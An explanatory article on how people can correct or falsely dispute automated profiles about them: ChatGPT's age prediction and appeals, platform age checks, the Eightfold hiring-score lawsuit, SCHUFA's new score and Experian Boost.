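A teenager gains much more from a false correction, because an adult account gives access to material the company wants to keep from minors. According to OpenAI's January 2026 announcement of its age prediction system, a ChatGPT account gets a restricted version whenever the company is unsure of the user's age or lacks information. This version, which OpenAI introduced in August under the name ChatGPT for Teens, limits graphic violence and sexual, romantic or violent role play, among other things.

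According to NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *AI Chatbots' Coming Age-Verification Headache* (2025), OpenAI promised in September 2025 to "prioritize safety ahead of privacy and freedom for teens". A company with those priorities should accept mistakenly placing more adults in the teenage version in order to miss fewer minors.

The only public error rate comes from a Wall Street Journal report that the system mistook minors for adults about 12% of the time, according to Keegan's *Amid safety failures, ChatGPT's planned "adult mode" caused concern within OpenAI*. The figure emerged during a dispute over OpenAI's plan to allow erotic content for adults, which the company has since postponed indefinitely. The Decoder puts the number of under-18s who use ChatGPT each week at about 100 million. If the error rate held for all of them, about 12 million minors would have adult accounts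 without having deceived anyone, except perhaps by giving a false birth date at sign-up.

OpenAI hasn't published how often the model misclassifies adults as minors, which determines how many honest people have to appeal. To illustrate the effect, suppose 100 of every 1,000 accounts belong to minors, and the model misses 12% of the minors and wrongly restricts 5% of the adults. Two thirds of the restricted adults appeal, as do 20 of the 88 restricted minors. The check accepts 90% of these adults and 10% of these minors. The last two rows assume a stricter model that misses only 5% of minors but restricts 15% of adults, with people appealing at the same rates.

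| | Minors treated as adults | Adults treated as minors | People who hand over a selfie or ID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 12 | 45 | 0 |
| After appeals | 14 | 18 | 50 |
| Stricter model alone | 5 | 135 | 0 |
| Stricter model after appeals | 7 | 54 | 112 |

False appeals add two minors to the twelve the model had already missed. Even if the check accepted half of the minors who appealed, it would let in ten, fewer than the model missed. Most minors with adult accounts never needed to ask for a correction, so a stricter appeal check would do little to keep them out. A good appeal process does make a stricter model easier to accept, because adults it misjudges can correct the mistake, but more than twice as many people then have to prove their age.

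### The appeal and what it costs

Users can see their age category in ChatGPT's settings but can't edit it, so an adult who disagrees with it has to send Persona a selfie, an ID or both. According to OpenAI's help page, Persona checks the ID's date of birth and whether its photo matches the selfie. Users may cover the ID number.

An ID is much better evidence of age than a face. CaraComp's *Age Verification Failures* (2026) notes that facial estimates can miss by a year or more. CaraComp sells face recognition software, so it has little reason to exaggerate the technology's weaknesses. An error of that size can reclassify someone of seventeen and a half as an adult, though it hardly matters for a forty-year-old. A boy who looks twenty could pass the selfie check without deceiving anyone. Others will try to use another person's face or document, which is why Persona asks for a live photo and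 compares it with the ID.

After an account passes an age check, OpenAI stops predicting the user's age from their behaviour. Adults therefore don't have to prove their age again, but a minor who wrongly passes could be treated as an adult until they turn 18.

Some adults may not be able to appeal. In January OpenAI promised that wrongly restricted users would always have a fast and simple way to confirm their age. By late November OpenAI's help page listed this as guaranteed only for adults whom an updated prediction had moved out of the adult version. Everyone else had to check whether their account offered the option, and a bug in the mobile apps showed the option to some people who couldn't use it.

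An honest adult has to give up some privacy to correct a wrong age estimate. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* found that many users objected less to the extra step than to handing over more personal details because a chatbot had misread them. OpenAI says it never receives the selfie or the ID, and that Persona deletes the images within seven days. Quick deletion limits the damage from a breach, which is a real risk. In October 2025, the chat service Discord said a breach at a contractor might have exposed ID photos from about 70,000 users. The contractor had used the photos to review age appeals.

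OpenAI shows no advertisements on accounts it believes belong to minors, so it has a financial reason to accept appeals from users who say they are adults. It earns less from an adult misclassified as a minor and may earn more from a minor misclassified as an adult. Lawsuits and regulators give it a reason to be stricter. Adults who dislike advertisements could also game the system by not appealing, which would do little harm.

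Correctly classifying a user as a teenager protects them only as well as the restricted version works. Fowler (2026), in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*, describes tests by Common Sense Media, an American group that reviews media for families. A tester posing as a 13-year-old, on an account linked to a parent, talked about self-harm for 15 minutes, and ChatGPT did not alert the parent. Longer conversations, some lasting an hour, did not trigger an alert either.

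### Video, social and gaming platforms

In August 2025, YouTube began estimating the ages of some American users from signals such as the videos they watch and how long they have had their accounts. Adults could appeal with a government ID, a selfie or a credit card. Android Authority's *ChatGPT is rolling out YouTube-style age prediction* (2026) said the system had wrongly caught "countless" adult accounts, though that is not a measured error rate. CaraComp's *Instagram Age Verification* (2026) said that adults whom Instagram's AI takes for teenagers can end up with private profiles and limited messages, and may need an ID or a face scan to remove these restrictions. It also said that Meta, which owns Instagram, had not described a full appeals process.

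Gaming platforms have an extra problem because some adults gain by passing as children. Roblox, a platform popular with children, announced in November 2025 that it would require an age check for chat and limit whom people could talk to by age. Accepting weak proof from anyone who claims to be younger would help an honest 12-year-old whom the system took for 16, but it would be dangerous where age decides who can talk to children. The platform therefore has to check claims to be younger as well as older, even though children are much less likely than adults to have an ID.

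### Hiring scores: the Eightfold case

Job applicants have more to gain from correcting their profiles in employers' screening software but, so far, much less opportunity to do so. In January 2026 two Californian job applicants sued Eightfold AI, whose customers include Microsoft and PayPal. Kistler and Bhaumik's *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Fair Credit Reporting Act* (2026) alleges that Eightfold gathers data from sources such as social media profiles, location records and device activity, and scores each applicant's "likelihood of success" from 0 to 5. It also alleges that employers typically look only at applicants with high scores, and that applicants can neither see nor correct the data from third parties.

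The plaintiffs argue that Eightfold is a consumer reporting agency, the same legal category as a credit bureau, and that its scores are consumer reports. Under this argument, they don't have to prove discrimination. The Fair Credit Reporting Act defines consumer reports broadly enough to cover information about a person's "character, general reputation, personal characteristics, or mode of living" when employers use it to choose staff. In 2024 the CFPB issued guidance that the Act covers algorithmic scores used for employment. The Trump administration withdrew the guidance in 2025, but the law firm Epstein Becker Green points out that this left the statute unchanged.

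Eightfold denies the allegations. In its motion to dismiss, it called itself a maker of software that employers build into their own systems, according to MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026). In a later brief, it denied that it compiles dossiers from third-party sources or sells reports, according to MLex's *Eightfold AI files reply in support of dismissing US privacy case* (2026). Whose data it uses could decide the case, because the Act exempts a company that reports only its own dealings with a person.

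An older ruling from the same federal district favours Eightfold. In *Sweet et al v. Linkedin Corporation*, Magistrate Judge Grewal (2015) dismissed a claim by Tracee Sweet, who had applied for a hospitality job through LinkedIn and objected to a feature that helped employers find people who had worked with an applicant. The judge reasoned that users had given LinkedIn their work histories in order to share them. That argument is harder to apply to a score, because applicants do not supply it. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers heard arguments on Eightfold's motion on 4 August 2026 and had not ruled by early September.

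### What it would mean to dispute a score

If the applicants win, an employer that wanted to reject someone because of a score would first have to send them a copy of the report and a summary of their rights, then wait a reasonable time, as the employment law firm Fisher Phillips (2026) sets out. The applicant could then dispute the report, which might give the wrong end date for her last job, label her an "introvert" (a label that Akin's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026) mentions) and score her 2.1.

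Her old employer can confirm the date, so she could dispute it as she would a late payment on a credit report. Nobody can verify "introvert". A credit bureau must delete what it can't verify, and if a court applied this rule literally, every applicant could remove any label they disliked. That might do little harm, since a label that nobody can check is weak evidence. But applicants could also have scores like the 2.1 removed, and everyone with a low score would ask for that. A court would more likely treat the score as Eightfold's opinion, and the applicant could then correct the date and ask for a new calculation.

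A dispute right would give applicants limited new power to cheat, because they already write their own CVs, but it would let them remove information that contradicts the CV. Suppose someone leaves out a job that ended in dismissal after three months, and the software finds it on an old profile page. They could claim that the page belongs to somebody else, and the information would be deleted unless the former employer replied. If Eightfold is right that it uses no such sources, applicants would have no such information to delete, and honest applicants would gain little from the right either.

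Timing is a bigger obstacle for honest people. A bureau has thirty days to investigate a dispute, and an employer may fill the job sooner. A correction made after that helps the applicant only if the same file is used in a later application.

### SCHUFA: a score people can add up themselves

SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency, has gone furthest in letting people inspect a forecast. On 17 March 2026 it introduced a new score that runs from 100 to 999 points. The score uses twelve criteria, each worth a set number of points, which people can add up themselves. The old method used about 250 data points, according to PwC Legal, and volunteers once tried to reconstruct its formula from donated data. SCHUFA says that people and companies now see the same score for the first time. People can also view their SCHUFA data online for free.

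A score like this lets people find errors in the calculation as well as in their data. In the United States, a class action alleged that a coding error at a credit bureau altered some scores for about three weeks in 2022, although the borrowers' own finances had not changed. Orrick's *Court grants preliminary approval of $100M FCRA class settlement* (2026) reports that a court gave preliminary approval to a $100 million settlement in August. A German can find this kind of error by adding up the twelve criteria and comparing the total with their score, but the US borrowers could not have found it even by checking every entry in their files.

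People still can't dispute the points themselves. The German consumer federation vzbv (2026) collected complaints from people whose rating had dropped from very good or excellent to "good", "acceptable" or "sufficient" although their finances hadn't changed. One called the drop neither transparent nor justified. The complaints aren't a representative sample, and some of the drops come from the change of method, since the old percentages don't convert into the new points. But the complaints show that people can follow a calculation and still have nothing to correct, because the data and arithmetic are right and they object to the weights.

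The published formula also shows how much a successful false dispute could raise a score. Someone with no payment disruptions, such as defaults or insolvency, receives 264 points on that criterion, more than a quarter of the maximum score, so a person who got a true default erased could gain up to 264 points. The formula shows people which entry to dispute but gives them no evidence against it, and SCHUFA can check a disputed default with the creditor that reported it.

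Other criteria, such as the age of a person's oldest credit card, are hard to fake but easy to influence. Someone might keep an old card open to raise their score without becoming any more reliable. By cutting its criteria to twelve, SCHUFA made the score easy to understand but also increased the effect of each such adjustment.

Applicants often still see a different score from the one their lender uses, because the lender hasn't switched from SCHUFA's older industry-specific scores. According to SCHUFA, only about 25% of the companies that used those scores had switched, including eight of its hundred largest score customers. It expected about half of all customers to have switched by the end of 2026. Banks generally need their supervisor's approval to switch.

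### Experian Boost: adding what a bank confirms

Experian Boost, which the American bureau launched in 2019, lets people add to their credit report without disputing anything. A person links a bank account, and software looks for regular payments such as phone, electricity and streaming bills. The person chooses which to add and can remove them later. Only on-time payments count, and the other two bureaus' reports don't change. Experian has advertised an average rise of about 13 points among people whose score goes up.

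Bank records prove the payments, so nobody can claim a year of electricity payments without making them. The records don't establish whose bills they were, so a student who pays the family's phone bill could add it. This is similar to becoming an authorised user on a relative's card, except that the student actually pays.

A larger weakness is that people choose which records to add. Suppose someone pays the phone company on time for a year but misses four electricity payments. If they add only the phone bill, lenders see the twelve good payments and none of the missed ones. The same problem appears in the theory of withheld data, where college applicants take two tests and report only the better score. Lenders know no less about the electricity payments than before, because most utilities never reported them. The harm arises only if the score gives a chosen record as much weight as a complete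 one.

People with short files gain the most from adding bills. For someone with one late payment in twelve, adding two bills, each with a year of on-time monthly payments, would cut the late payment's share of the record from 8% to less than 3%. Lenders could still see the late payment, whereas a successful false dispute would remove it from the file.

### Who supplies the proof and who pays for a mistake

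| Profile | Gain from a false correction | Who supplies the proof | What the person can do | Who bears a false correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot memory | Very small | Nobody | Add and delete | Mostly the user |
| Advertising interests | Very small | Nobody | Add and delete | Advertisers, slightly |
| ChatGPT age category | Access to the adult version | The issuer of an ID, or a face estimate | Replace the category | The minor |
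| Eightfold score | A better chance of an interview | No process, according to the lawsuit | Neither, according to the lawsuit | The employer and rival applicants |
| SCHUFA score | Easier credit | The creditor | Correct or delete wrong entries | Lenders and other borrowers |
| Experian Boost | A somewhat higher score | The linked bank | Add, and remove what they added | Lenders and other borrowers |
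| US credit dispute | Easier credit | The furnisher | Change or delete entries | Lenders and other borrowers |

The last two rows concern the same kind of file and the same lenders, but they differ in what happens when nobody answers. If a bank sends no data, Boost adds nothing to the report. If a furnisher doesn't reply to a dispute, the bureau deletes the entry. Cheating through Boost therefore requires a record that the person can't write themselves, while a false dispute can succeed if the furnisher just fails to reply. Boost's default is safer, but it also means Boost can't help anyone whose file contains a stranger's debt.

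ChatGPT keeps its restrictions in place after a failed age check, so honest adults without an acceptable document are treated like people who offer no proof. That seems tolerable for a chatbot that still works with some topics limited, but the same rule would be much harsher for a mortgage application.

False corrections also harm different people in lending and hiring. When a false correction removes a real default from a borrower's record, the lender spreads the cost over many other borrowers, who don't notice. In hiring, the loss can fall on one person. If an employer interviews ten people and a false correction moves an applicant from twelfth place to ninth, the person who was tenth loses the interview and never finds out why.

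The companies that keep these profiles know more about corrections than they publish. OpenAI could report how many accounts it restricts, how many account holders appeal, what share of appeals succeed, and how often a selfie passes someone whom an ID would have failed. SCHUFA could report how many disputed entries creditors confirm and how many it deletes because the creditor didn't answer. Experian advertises how many points Boost adds, but doesn't report whether people with a boosted 650 default more often than people who reached 650 without it. CFPB researchers made that comparison for borrowers whose court records were removed from their credit reports in 2017, and Experian already receives the repayment data to do the same for Boost.
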